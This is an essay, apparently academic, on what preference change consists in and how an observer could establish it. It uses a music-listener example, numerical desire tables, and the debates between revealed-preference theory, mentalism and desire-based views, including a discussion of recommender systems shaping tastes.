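# Preference change: what an account of it must distinguish, and how to establish that preferences have shifted

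## What preferences are and why a science of them needs an account of change

A preference is a person's ranking of one alternative against another: tea above coffee, or a week in the hills above a week by the sea. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy. Philosophers build theories of rational choice on them, and some also hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies that person's preferences. Companies that run music and video services estimate preferences to decide what to show a user next. Much of this work treats preferences as fixed for the period under study. But people's preferences do seem to change, and researchers who study this ask what such a change consists in, how to describe it, and how an observer could tell that it has happened.

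Suppose a music service offers a listener a choice between folk and metal ten times in March, and she picks folk seven times. In September it offers the choice ten more times, and she picks folk three times. Her choices have changed. Her preference may have changed too, or she may have learned something about the songs, faced a different price, been in a different mood, or picked metal more often by chance.

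### Rankings, and the numbers that record them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they belong to an agent, so "she prefers folk" does not mean that folk is better. They are comparative because they evaluate one thing relative to another, whereas a desire has a single object.

Logicians write A ≻ B for strict preference (A ranks above B), A ∼ B for indifference (the two rank level), and A ≽ B when either holds. By definition, a person cannot strictly prefer folk music to metal and metal to folk at the same time. They can hold those preferences at different times without contradiction, and the simplest change of preference would be folk ≻ metal in March and metal ≻ folk in September.

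Completeness is one of two conditions that decision theorists usually add. It requires that for any two alternatives, a person ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. People often don't meet this condition, because they have never considered the pair or because they cannot compare the two (the Encyclopedia's example is the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda). Someone who hears metal music for the first time, and only then ranks it, has gained a preference without reversing one, and an observer who counts only reversals will miss that change.

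Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A, pays to get C, pays to get B, then pays to get A back, so she ends with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. Critics dispute the argument's assumption that she will always pay something for a preferred swap, whatever she has already spent. Transitivity also faces counterexamples. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in coffee, so if each cup in a row of a thousand has one more grain than the last, a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still clearly prefer the first to the last. If transitivity does hold, preferences rarely change one at a time. A listener who ranks folk above jazz and jazz above metal cannot move metal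 above folk without changing at least one of her other two rankings.

A utility is a number assigned to each option in a ranking, so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. This is possible only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Any numbers in the right order will do. If a model gives folk 2 and metal 1 in March, and folk 900 and metal 3 in September, the listener's ranking is the same in both months. A theorist needs a richer scale to say that she prefers folk *by more* than she used to, and usually constructs one from her choices among gambles. Utility is also not an amount of pleasure, though nineteenth-century economists largely thought of it that way. The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings.

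An observer can infer the ranking by watching what a person chooses (revealed preference) or by asking her (stated preference). The simplest revealed-preference rule counts X as at least as good as Y if the person ever picks X from a set that also contains Y. The listener picked each kind of music over the other at least once in March, so by this rule she was indifferent between them. She was also indifferent in September, so by this rule her preferences did not change. An observer who concludes that she preferred folk in March because she picked it seven times out of ten is inferring preference from the *rate* of choice, which already involves interpretation.

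A stricter condition, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, rules out choosing X and rejecting Y from one set while choosing Y and rejecting X from another. The axiom doesn't consider when choices are made, so someone who always picked folk over metal in March and metal over folk in September would satisfy it within each month but violate it over the year. An observer could call her inconsistent or say she had two rankings, one after the other, and the axiom gives no basis for preferring either description.

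### The proposal for a preference science

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a new multidisciplinary field, "preference science" to study what preferences are and how they change. They want it because of artificial intelligence, particularly recommender systems, which learn a user's tastes from past behaviour and select what to show next.

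Franklin and colleagues deliberately define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious and reflective or unconscious and automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. This includes habits and emotional reactions as well as considered rankings. They also treat motivation as part of preference in this broad sense, including what behavioural science calls "reflective motivation", which includes beliefs about the consequences of acting. On that reading, a listener who merely learns that the metal albums are better recorded might count as having changed her preference. Separating a change of taste from a change of belief requires a narrower notion, and the comparative one above is a better place to start.

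The proposal centres on a causal diagram with four parts: preference, behaviour, capability (a person's physical and psychological skills, including knowledge) and choice architecture (the physical and social environment in which the person acts). Behaviour influences each of the other three and is influenced by them. Capability also affects preference, since people tend to like what they find easy, and choice architecture affects both preference and capability.

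A new home screen that puts metal at the top might influence the listener through choice architecture. Learning to tell one metal band from another might influence her through capability. If playing metal made her like it, whatever her first reason for playing it, her behaviour would have influenced her preference.

Franklin and colleagues use this diagram to argue that a system that learns preferences may also change them. The service infers what the listener likes from what she plays, then changes what it shows her. This changes what she plays, which in turn affects what she likes. The service then learns from her new behaviour, which can create a runaway feedback loop. Commercial recommenders are designed to increase clicks, purchases and time on the platform, so they can change people's tastes without anyone intending it. Franklin and colleagues call this an externality of changing behaviour.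 It is also a problem for the proposal, which they quote from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an AI system's objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. A system that can change preferences could meet that objective without serving the preferences people started with.

This is a plausible account of how such a thing could happen, but it is weaker as evidence that it has happened. The paper cites a study of YouTube which found that such a system will recommend extremist content to keep users engaged. As reported there, that finding concerns what the system recommends and leaves open what viewers came to want. The paper acknowledges that the effect on preference is "less evident" than the effect on behaviour, yet a few sentences later it treats preference change as already present.

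In the proposal's diagram, choice architecture and capability both act on behaviour directly, without passing through preference, so behaviour can change when preference has not. A new home screen could take the listener from seven folk picks to three without changing her taste. Franklin and colleagues rightly ask for experiments that vary behaviour, capability and choice architecture and measure preference, but they do not say how to measure it separately from behaviour. They acknowledge that both familiar methods have faults. Choices reveal preferences only partially, because people have limited time and knowledge. When asked about their preferences, people can answer dishonestly, and the wording of the questions can sway their answers.

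The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four good general reasons to think that preferences change. Explanations that appeal to habit, imitation or parental influence have often succeeded. Changes in the body, such as ageing or shifts in blood sugar, go along with changes in behaviour. Most people can remember wanting things they no longer want. And it is hard to make sense of refining one's taste, or of restraining one's future self, if tastes never change. These reasons make it likely that people's preferences change over a lifetime, but they do little to show whether a particular listener's preferences changed between March and September.

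### Whether a preference is more than a pattern of choice

The demand for a test assumes that there is something to test for. Behaviourism about preferences, an influential tradition, denies this and holds that a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses. The tradition goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who set out in 1938 to rid economics of unobservable utility. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish two claims. The first is that economists should use only data on choices as evidence. The second is that there is nothing to a preference beyond the choices. Someone can accept the first claim and still believe that choices are evidence of something else, as the term "revealed preference" suggests. Here, "behaviourism" means only the second claim.

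The view that preferences are choices has attractions. Choices are most of what economists can observe, and economists who accept the view need not make a risky inference from choices to preferences. The theory also applies whatever goes on inside the chooser, so economists do not have to wait for psychologists to agree. The research programme has produced useful tools, including methods for constructing a utility function from a finite record of choices and using it to predict new choices.

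*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) sets out the two standard objections to the view that preferences are just choices. In the argument from belief, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado. His choice doesn't reveal a liking for wasabi, but nobody can see that without knowing what he believed. The argument from causality is that an event cannot cause itself. If preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means only that she chose it because she chose it.

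Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) offers the behaviourist a serious reply to the argument from belief. The behaviourist can include beliefs in the description of the options and still treat preference itself as behavioural. On this view, Sam chose what he took to be avocado, and that is what he preferred. The reply would also let a behaviourist deny that the listener faced the same menu twice if, for instance, she had come to believe something new about the folk songs.

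Now suppose that the menu really was the same in March and September, as the listener herself saw it. For someone who identifies her preference with her pattern of choice, there is nothing left to find out. The pattern is different, so the preference is different, by definition. (A behaviourist who means how she *would* choose, and not just how she did, still has to estimate that from a handful of picks, but that is a problem of sampling.)

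The same view also makes it easy to reach the opposite verdict, that the listener's preferences never changed. Beck discusses an example of Thoma's in which a woman drinks coffee one day for the taste, and tea the next to stay calm before an important meeting. A single consistent ranking covers both days if the options are "coffee on an ordinary day", "tea before a meeting" and so on. The listener's ranking likewise stays the same if "folk in March" and "folk in September" are separate options. A behaviourist can correctly reply that some descriptions predict later choices better than others, but it is hard to see what fact about the *listener* a modeller would have got wrong by picking the less convenient one.

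Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that, together with beliefs, cause choices. Dietrich and List defend this view by analogy with physics. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic decision contain preferences and beliefs, so, they argue, economists should provisionally accept that these exist too. How persuasive this is depends on how much one trusts the economic theories.

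Dietrich and List discuss a polite dinner guest, an example they take from the economist Amartya Sen. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. If we look only at his choices, he has gone from preferring medium over small to preferring small over medium. But he may have wanted the same things throughout, a decent-sized apple and not to be seen taking the biggest. Other explanations fit the same choices. Dietrich and List point out that rival explanations can still differ in what they predict the guest would say if asked, and in what he would do in situations nobody has yet observed. For example, the politeness explanation predicts that he would take the large apple at home, where he has no one to be polite to.

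Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour results. The listener's preference for folk would be whatever in her, given her beliefs, leads her to pick folk, say she likes it better, search for it when the service doesn't offer it and perhaps pay a little more for it. Dietrich and List draw on this idea, and Beck argues that it keeps what was attractive in behaviourism, since the theorist need not specify the underlying mechanism. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: neither behavioural nor mental*, similarly treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and that different kinds of mechanism can underlie.

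Mentalism and functionalism both face problems. Thoma objects that the preferences in formal choice theory are much more finely specified than anything in everyday talk of wanting, so they don't play the role functionalists assign them. Thoma adds that there is little evidence that people form such detailed attitudes before they choose. Mentalists also disagree about what kind of state a preference is. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes it to be an all-things-considered judgement that one thing is better than another. Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), replies that economics needs no such explicit definition.

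The question about the listener doesn't depend on most of this dispute. It requires only that a preference be something distinct from her choices that, together with her beliefs, helps cause them. Her preference can then stay the same while her choices change, and it can have effects other than the twenty recorded picks. An observer would have to look at those other effects to answer the question.

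### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they prefer. A smoker may wish that he did not want to smoke, and the listener may wish she were the kind of person who enjoys folk. Franklin and colleagues call these meta-preferences and think that any ethics of preference change needs them. Many writers say that serving someone's interests means serving the preferences she would have if she were calm, rational and fully informed. Franklin and colleagues object that a person may not want calm and full information to govern her preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences come out when they are not calm. They add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

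*Preference-change preferences* are preferences about how one's preferences form. The listener might be glad to come to love metal by listening closely to it, but object to acquiring the same taste through a technique she could not notice. Franklin and colleagues draw on an account in which unconscious methods are wrong because they prevent a person from understanding why she wants what she wants, while learning and deliberate work on one's character are acceptable.

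The paper uses these notions to separate preference change, permissible preference change and preference manipulation. It does not sharply define the boundary between permissible change and manipulation, though it leans towards the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that influence is manipulative when it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Calling a change permissible or manipulative is a judgement about how it came about, so it presupposes that a preference has changed. Influence on behaviour can be objectionable even when no preference has changed. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which the paper cites, prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause harm, and a technique could do both without changing any preference. If the music service had hidden the folk songs where the listener could not find them, she would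 have a complaint whether or not her taste had changed. To complain that the service had manipulated her preference, she would also need to show that her preference had changed.

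## Deciding whether a desire or a comparative preference has changed

Suppose the listener says in September that she has gone off folk. She may mean that she now ranks it below metal, which is a change in a comparative preference. Or she may mean that she wants to hear it less than she did in March, which is a change in the strength of a desire. Her desire for folk could weaken even if she still ranks it above metal, for example because she has gone off metal too.

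Philosophers usually define a desire by its role, as functionalists define a preference. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) describes a widely accepted picture, which owes much to David Hume, in which desires join with beliefs to produce action and no particular feeling has to be present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't have one right away, she will typically feel the urge to have one.

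The strength of a desire is harder to determine. A desire can be strong because it readily moves someone to act, is felt intensely, keeps coming back or lasts for years, and it can be strong in one of these ways but weak in another. Baker argues in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire* that defining strength by motivation and felt intensity leaves it massively indeterminate. The example that follows gives each desire a single number, which is a considerable idealisation.

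### Two desires and an outside option

Suppose that in March the listener's desire for folk has strength 6 and her desire for metal has strength 4. She can also play nothing (her outside option), and her desire for silence has strength 5. She would put folk on, but she would rather sit in silence than listen to metal. Here are four things that might have happened by September.

| What happened | Folk | Metal | Silence | Ranking in September |
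|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 5 | folk ≻ silence ≻ metal |
| Both desires rose | 9 | 7 | 5 | folk ≻ metal ≻ silence |
| The two desires traded places | 4 | 6 | 5 | metal ≻ silence ≻ folk |
| Both desires fell | 3 | 1 | 5 | silence ≻ folk ≻ metal |
| Only the desire for metal rose | 6 | 7 | 5 | metal ≻ folk ≻ silence |

If the service only ever makes her choose between folk and metal, she still picks folk, as she did in March, whether both desires have risen and she is glad to hear either, or both have fallen and she wants neither. She picks metal if the two desires have traded places, but also if only her desire for metal has risen. In the second case she wants folk as much as ever, so the service would be wrong to conclude from her picks that she had lost interest in folk.

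Adding silence to the comparison distinguishes all four, since each gives a different ranking. If her desire for silence has stayed at 5, an observer can also partly work out which desires changed. When metal ranks above silence and folk below it, both desires must have changed, because each has crossed 5. When the order is metal, folk, silence, the desire for metal must have risen, but the desire for folk may have changed as well (strengths of 8 and 9 would give the same order). The ranking doesn't show a change that moves no desire past another, so her desire for folk could go from 6 to 60 without altering it.

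All of this assumes that the listener's desire for silence has not changed. Suppose instead that her desires for folk and metal stay at 6 and 4, but she now lives alone and finds silence oppressive, so her desire for it falls from 5 to 3. Her ranking is now folk, metal, silence, as it would be if her desires for folk and metal had both risen. The observer would wrongly report that she had come to want music more.

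An observer can sometimes use gambles to tell whether her desires for music rose or her desire for silence fell. The observer offers her a choice between metal for certain and a gamble that gives her folk with probability p and otherwise silence, then finds the p at which she is indifferent (assuming that she values a gamble at its probability-weighted average). If both musical desires rose, the equation is 7 = 9p + 5(1 − p), so p is 1/2. If silence fell to 3, it is 4 = 6p + 3(1 − p), so p is 1/3, and the observer can tell the two cases apart. But if silence fell to 2, it is 4 = 6p + 2(1 − p), and p is 1/2 again. No other gamble would distinguish this case from the first, because the strengths 9, 7 and 5 are 6, 4 and 2 with 3 added to each, and adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which gamble she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most attempts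 to measure preferences aim for an interval scale of this kind, on which differences between numbers are meaningful. Comparing ratios as well requires a scale with a natural zero.

### Which attitude is basic

Whether wanting both kinds of music more really differs from wanting silence correspondingly less depends on whether desires or comparative preferences are basic.

The blog post *Desires and Preferences* (2007) treats desires as more basic than preferences. If |X| is the strength of a person's desire for X, she should prefer X to Y exactly when |X| > |Y|. The post tentatively treats talk of preferences as just a way of reporting relative strengths. Franklin and colleagues similarly suggest treating a preference as a comparison between desires, each with its own intensity. On this view, there is a fact about whether the listener's desires have strengths 9, 7 and 5 or 6, 4 and 2, even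 if none of her choices could reveal it.

Decision theorists have mostly treated comparisons between pairs of options, instead, as the ultimate basis for rational choice. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, calls this the orthodox approach and attributes it to Richard Jeffrey, Leonard Savage, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The motives Jian finds for it are mainly methodological, in that comparisons are easier to measure from choices and yield a ranking directly. If strengths of desire are only numbers constructed from comparisons, then 9, 7, 5 and 6, 4, 2 describe the same preferences, much as the heights of three floors can be given from the street or from sea level. But ease of measurement is a weak reason for thinking that minds work by comparison.

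Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, argues that two more promising considerations fail to settle the matter: the structure of rational choice theory, and which kind of state a mind could use with less computation. The structure of the theory may not help because the formula "A ≻ B if and only if u(A) > u(B)" fits both someone who compares two desires and someone whose comparisons a theorist has written down as numbers. Schulz then leans towards preferences because they make it easier to explain certain observed patterns in people's decisions. This is a modest reason, since a theory of desires might explain the same patterns with some additions.

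Cyclic preferences are a possible example of these additions. If |X| > |Y| and |Y| > |Z|, then |X| > |Z|, so on the simple desire-based view nobody can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The blog post points out that this makes intransitive preferences impossible, whereas most people would call them merely irrational. The simple view also affects what counts as change. Suppose that in one evening the listener picks folk over jazz, jazz over metal and metal over folk. Someone who holds the simple view has to say that one of her desires changed during the evening, or that one of her picks didn't reflect her desires. Someone who takes preferences as basic can say that she had the same cyclic preferences all evening.

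The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how a cycle could arise, from a choice among boxes of Christmas ornaments. Each box holds a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the other two colours seem equally attractive to her. Desires of fixed strength can produce this if she overlooks small differences. Give the balls these strengths, and suppose that she notices a difference of 2 but not a difference of 1:

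| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

When she compares boxes 1 and 2, she notices only the red balls; with 2 and 3, only the green; and with 3 and 1, only the blue. Her preferences form a cycle even though every box has the same total and none of her desires has changed. So cycles don't refute the idea that desires are basic, but they do refute the simple rule that she prefers whichever box she desires more. Anyone who drops that rule has to say how desires combine into a preference.

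The simple rule also has trouble with options that people can't rank. *Value Relations* (Rabinowicz, 2011) offers a more flexible version, in which preferring one thing to another is favouring it to a greater degree, but degrees need not be numbers and some may be incommensurable. Rabinowicz is analysing what makes one thing better than another, not how tastes develop, but an example from that work also applies to preference change. A trip to Australia and a trip to South America may be so different that neither seems better, and taking $100 off the price of the Australian trip still doesn't make it better than the South American one.

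Rabinowicz points out that we can't represent these attitudes by giving each trip a range of strengths and counting one trip as better than another only if its whole range is higher. Suppose that a discount makes each trip better than the same trip at full price, but not better than the other trip at full price. Take whichever full-price trip has the higher top to its range, say Australia. The range for the discounted Australian trip lies wholly above that top, so it also lies wholly above the range for South America at full price. The model therefore counts the discounted Australian trip as better than the full-price South American one, which contradicts what we supposed. A person with attitudes like these could come to want Australia a little more and still have no preference between the two trips. A model that used numbers, or even ranges, would either imply a new preference or leave out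 the new desire.

If desires are basic, a person's preferences change only when at least one of her desires changes, or the way she compares them does, but her desires can change a great deal without altering any preference. If preferences are basic, she can come to want folk music more only if it rises relative to something else, such as silence or a sum of money. Nothing would have changed if she came to want everything more by the same amount. That sounds wrong for someone who has come out of a long depression and wants things again. A defender of the view that preferences are basic could answer that she now ranks getting up above staying in bed, and that her recovery consists in this change. That is a fair answer, but it works only because her desire to stay in bed hasn't grown as much as her other desires.

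### Defining "good" by "better", and the reverse

The listener can say that metal is good without saying what it is better than. Logicians have tried to define one-place words like "good" in terms of comparisons like "better than", and vice versa. If "good" means "wanted", these definitions affect when an observer should say that the listener has stopped wanting something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of defining "good" in terms of "better". A. P. Brogan proposed in 1919 that something is good if it is better than its negation, so folk music is good if hearing it is better than not hearing it. The other way is to treat some things as neutral and call something good if it is better than one of them. In the best-known version, by Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa, a state of affairs is neutral if it is neither better nor worse than its negation.

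These definitions can give different results for the listener. In the case where only her desire for metal rose, folk is 6, metal 7 and silence 5. Suppose that whenever she doesn't hear folk, she gets the best of what is left. In March that was silence, so hearing folk was better than not hearing it. In September it is metal, so hearing folk is worse. By Brogan's definition she has stopped wanting folk, although her desire for it has not changed. If an observer instead treats silence as neutral, the listener still wants folk, because she still prefers it to silence. That result is more useful for studying change, but the difficulty about silence remains, since silence may itself have become more or less attractive.

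Defining "better" in terms of "good" takes a different method. Johan van Benthem suggested that x is better than y if, when someone considers just those two, x is good and y is not. Another definition uses "bad" and says that x is better than y if y is bad and x is not. The two definitions conflict when x is good and y is neither good nor bad, because only the first then ranks x above y. Sven Ove Hansson and Fenrong Liu proposed in 2014 that meeting either condition should be enough.

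Their definition works in one direction only, because a preference doesn't show whether someone thinks the preferred option is good. The listener prefers folk to metal if she finds folk good and metal all right, but also if she finds folk all right and metal bad. The same information is lost when both her desires rise or fall together. The definition also makes "good" depend on what else is under consideration, so she may call folk good next to metal in March and not good next to jazz in September without having changed in any way.

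### Judging things together or one at a time

The listener's numbers so far have stayed the same whatever else was on offer. But people can judge the same object differently when they compare it with an alternative than when they judge it on its own. Franklin and colleagues cite a 1992 article on allocation decisions by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White for this finding, and conclude that a science of preference needs both desires and comparative preferences.

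Jian offers a philosophical account of how judgements of an option by itself could conflict with judgements that compare it with another. Chad cherishes his quiet marriage when he thinks about it by itself. But whenever he compares it with a new relationship, the new relationship seems endearingly quirky and he favours it, so he leaves the marriage. Without the mundane marriage for contrast, the new relationship loses its charm, and he no longer thinks well of it.

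Chad is invented, but Jian supports the mechanism with a large body of psychological experiments in which contrast with one object shifts people's judgements about the features of another. Jian's argument adds that a rival option can supply the contrast. Suppose that a snobbish buyer strongly wants any car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar doesn't strike him as expensive enough by itself, but it does beside a very cheap Kia. The Kia is roomy and economical, and he would be happy to have it when he considers it alone.

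Suppose that his desire for the Kia is 6, for the Jaguar alone 4, and for no car 5, and that the Jaguar gains 3 whenever the Kia makes it look expensive. If he is offered one car at a time, he accepts the Kia and declines the Jaguar. If he is offered both, he takes the Jaguar, by 7 to 6. Taken together, his choices suggest that he prefers the Kia to no car, no car to the Jaguar, and the Jaguar to the Kia. This cycle might make an observer suspicious, but contrast doesn't always produce one. Jian gives Chad a third option, leaving both partners, which he likes least however he considers it. His pairwise comparisons then give a consistent ranking, with the new relationship first, the marriage second and being alone last. Yet he would rank the marriage above the new relationship if he judged each separately.

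On Jian's explanation, the buyer wants a car expensive enough to impress people throughout, and only his judgement of whether the Jaguar qualifies shifts. This looks more like a change of belief than of desire. One could also say that his desire for the Jaguar rises when the Kia appears and falls when the Kia goes, which would be a real but very brief change in desire. Other effects of a rival option that Jian takes from earlier work would need other descriptions: the rival may help someone notice merits they had missed, give the first option a new relational feature (an affair is exciting partly because it is an affair), or make a different consideration salient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers hold that people construct their overall preferences when someone elicits them. If they are right, the buyer had no settled preference between the cars for the Kia to disturb.

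Jian thinks it is hard to show that comparative judgements should take priority as a basis for choice, because they rest on a distorted view of an option's own features and are liable to end in disappointment once the rival option is gone. Jian concedes that judging options singly can also mislead. An observer who wants to know only whether the listener has changed doesn't need to decide which kind of judgement is the better basis for choice, provided that the listener judges songs in the same way both times. If the service played her one song at a time in March and showed her two side by side in September, a reversal in her preference could come entirely from the change in presentation.

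### Wanting and liking

Liking something can mean enjoying it when one has it, while wanting it can mean being drawn to get it, though in ordinary speech "she likes metal" and "she wants to hear metal" are nearly interchangeable. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separate the two in their work on addiction, where a person may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

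The broad definition of preference from Franklin and colleagues is based on liking, while Pettit's account of desire is about wanting. If the listener comes to enjoy metal whenever it is playing but never thinks to put it on, her preferences have changed by the first definition, but her desire to hear metal has not. Her desire could also grow without her liking metal any more. She might reach for the same metal album every morning, with growing urgency, and enjoy it no more than she did in March.

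So an observer has to decide beforehand whether a claim about her taste concerns wanting or liking. A record of what she plays is closer to evidence of wanting, while her answer when asked after a song whether she enjoyed it is closer to evidence of liking. When the two disagree, both may be accurate.

### What each measure can pick up

The folk, metal and silence example also shows what different measures would detect. Suppose the listener always picks the option she wants most, and one unit of desire is worth one dollar to her. Her price for folk is then the most she would pay to hear folk instead of silence, and a negative price is the amount someone would have to pay her to listen.

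| What happened | Folk or metal? | Folk, metal or nothing? | Folk or nothing? | Metal or nothing? | Price for folk | Price for metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | folk | folk | folk | nothing | $1 | −$1 |
| Both desires rose | folk | folk | folk | metal | $4 | $2 |
| The two desires traded places | metal | metal | nothing | metal | −$1 | $1 |
| Both desires fell | folk | nothing | nothing | nothing | −$2 | −$4 |
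| Only the desire for metal rose | metal | metal | folk | metal | $1 | $2 |
| Silence fell to 3 | folk | folk | folk | metal | $3 | $1 |

A forced choice between folk and metal detects only a reversal in the listener's preference. Adding a "play nothing" button also shows when she has stopped wanting both. But this three-way choice still records only her top option, so she presses "metal" whether her desire for folk has collapsed or stayed the same. To tell these cases apart, the service has to offer folk by itself and let her decline. Single offers can't distinguish a rise in both desires from a rise in only her desire for metal, since she accepts both kinds of music in either case. Establishing her full ranking of the three options requires the forced choice and both single offers.

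Prices reveal changes of degree that no ranking shows. If her desire for folk rose from 6 to 8 and nothing else changed, all of her choices in the table would be the same as in March, but her price for folk would rise from $1 to $3. Prices also distinguish a rise in both musical desires from a fall in her desire for silence to 3. They can't do so if her desire for silence falls to 2, because she would then pay $4 for folk and $2 for metal, just as she would if both musical desires had risen by 3. Prices also depend on her desire for money, so a pay rise that made a dollar matter half as much to her would double every price in the table.

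A rating covers one thing at a time, so it is the only one of the four measures that could in principle show that she wants music more, rather than just wanting silence less. But in practice she may rate metal by comparing it with whatever she heard last, report how much she enjoyed a song when the observer wanted to know how much she wants to hear it again, or use the scale differently in September. Franklin and colleagues report that recommender systems have largely stopped relying on users' ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. That may be sensible for a company that wants to predict what she will play next, but it leaves the company with little evidence of a change in desire that has not yet affected what she plays.

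## Separating a change of taste from a change of belief

A stranger offers a man one of two lottery tickets. The man doesn't care which he gets until he learns that the left-hand ticket has this week's winning number. Now he prefers that one. His preferences have changed, but his tastes have not, because he wanted a winning ticket all along.

Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* uses this case to separate derived preferences from fundamental ones. A person holds a derived preference because of another preference and a belief connecting the two. The man prefers the left-hand ticket because he prefers winning to losing and believes that this ticket will win. A fundamental preference does not depend on another preference and beliefs in this way.

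If the listener picks metal in September because she has learned that the metal albums are better recorded, her beliefs have changed, as with the man with the tickets. If she has come to like the sound of metal more for its own sake, her taste has changed, though her picks could be the same in both cases.

### What makes a preference fundamental

Strohmaier and Messerli offer two tests for whether a preference is fundamental. On the grounding test, it is fundamental if no other preference, together with beliefs, makes it the case that the person has it. Grounding differs from causation because once the man prefers winning and believes that the left-hand ticket will win, nothing further has to happen for him to prefer that ticket. On the justification test, a preference is fundamental if none of the person's other preferences, together with beliefs, justifies it. If someone keeps asking the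 man why he wants something, he will eventually answer that he just likes one thing more than another.

Strohmaier and Messerli assume that the two tests agree in a well-functioning mind, though they call this assumption optimistic. The tests can disagree in a mind that is working less well. Suppose that a student's preference for David Bowie over the Bee Gees grounds her preference for mathematics over sociology, though she believes nothing that would connect the two. Her preference for mathematics is then derived on the grounding test but fundamental on the justification test. An observer who relied on asking for her reasons would wrongly classify it as fundamental on the grounding test, because she has no reason to give.

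The content of a preference doesn't show whether it is fundamental or depends on something further. One believer prefers to obey God because she prefers to do good and thinks that God commands it, while another prefers to do good because she prefers to obey God. They want the same two things, but if both stopped believing that God commands the good, the first would lose her reason to obey and the second her reason to do good. In a plainer example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

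Some preferences seem to rest on both taste and belief. A citizen may prefer democracy to authoritarian rule for its own sake and also because he thinks it reduces corruption. If he stopped believing that, he would lose one reason for his preference but still hold it. So if an observer changes someone's belief and the preference survives, the preference did not rest on that belief alone.

Information can also change a fundamental preference. In another of Strohmaier and Messerli's cases, a person who loves social events learns from a letter that someone she loved has died, and she loses her taste for company. The news caused the change, but it gave her no reason to think that social events were a worse way of getting something else she wanted. By contrast, someone who goes to parties only to see one friend has a derived preference for parties. She stops going when she learns that the friend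 has died, because the news removes the belief that supported her preference.

An observer therefore can't classify a change as one of belief just because it followed a piece of news. It would help to know what happens when the news turns out to be false. The woman who went to see her friend should start going again once she learns that he is alive. The grieving woman might not, if the shock has changed her. (Relief might also restore her old taste, so a return to parties would show less than a failure to return.)

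### Whether any preferences are fundamental

The economist Ken Binmore uses a stricter notion. As the philosopher Richard Bradley reads him, a preference is *intrinsic* if nothing the person could learn would change it. Bradley doubts that anyone has such preferences. Most people want to be wealthy, attractive and healthy, but not if this would make others envious enough to kill them. Even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs.

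Strohmaier and Messerli can accept this. The outgoing woman's love of company was not intrinsic in Binmore's sense, because a letter ended it. But it could still have been fundamental while it lasted, since a preference that information can change need not be based on information.

Bradley's examples also suggest a more troubling possibility, that every preference rests on other preferences and beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the chain of supporting preferences would then have to be infinite or circular. A finite brain can't store infinitely many preferences. And it would be odd to defend a preference for philosophy over finance by saying that one prefers thought to money, and then to defend the preference for thought by saying that one prefers philosophy to finance. They add that people often report brute tastes. Someone may prefer the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5 because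 of happy hours with a second-hand children's book, but those hours explain how she got the preference without justifying it.

The argument about infinite chains is convincing. The argument about circles is less convincing because it assumes that support runs in only one direction, which anyone who thinks attitudes can support each other will reject. Strohmaier and Messerli have a fallback that doesn't need this assumption. Even if a person's beliefs and desires form a network with no bottom layer, a change in the network can start with a belief or with a desire. Bradley calls a change that starts with a desire "desire-driven". That distinction could be enough for an observer of the listener.

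### Two films and a guaranteed good one

The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty represents beliefs and tastes separately. A person chooses among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, which she may not know. Her beliefs are probabilities of states, and her tastes are utilities of outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the states, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. She prefers the act with the higher expected utility, so her preference between two acts can change because her probabilities changed or because her utilities did.

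Suppose in March a viewer thinks film A has a 0.4 probability of being good. A is worth 10 to her if it is good and 0 if it is bad, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Film B is certain to be worth 6, so she picks B. In September she picks A. She may have come to think that A is probably good, or she may want to see a good film of that sort more than she did in March.

| | March | September, if her belief changed | September, if her taste changed |
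|---|---|---|---|
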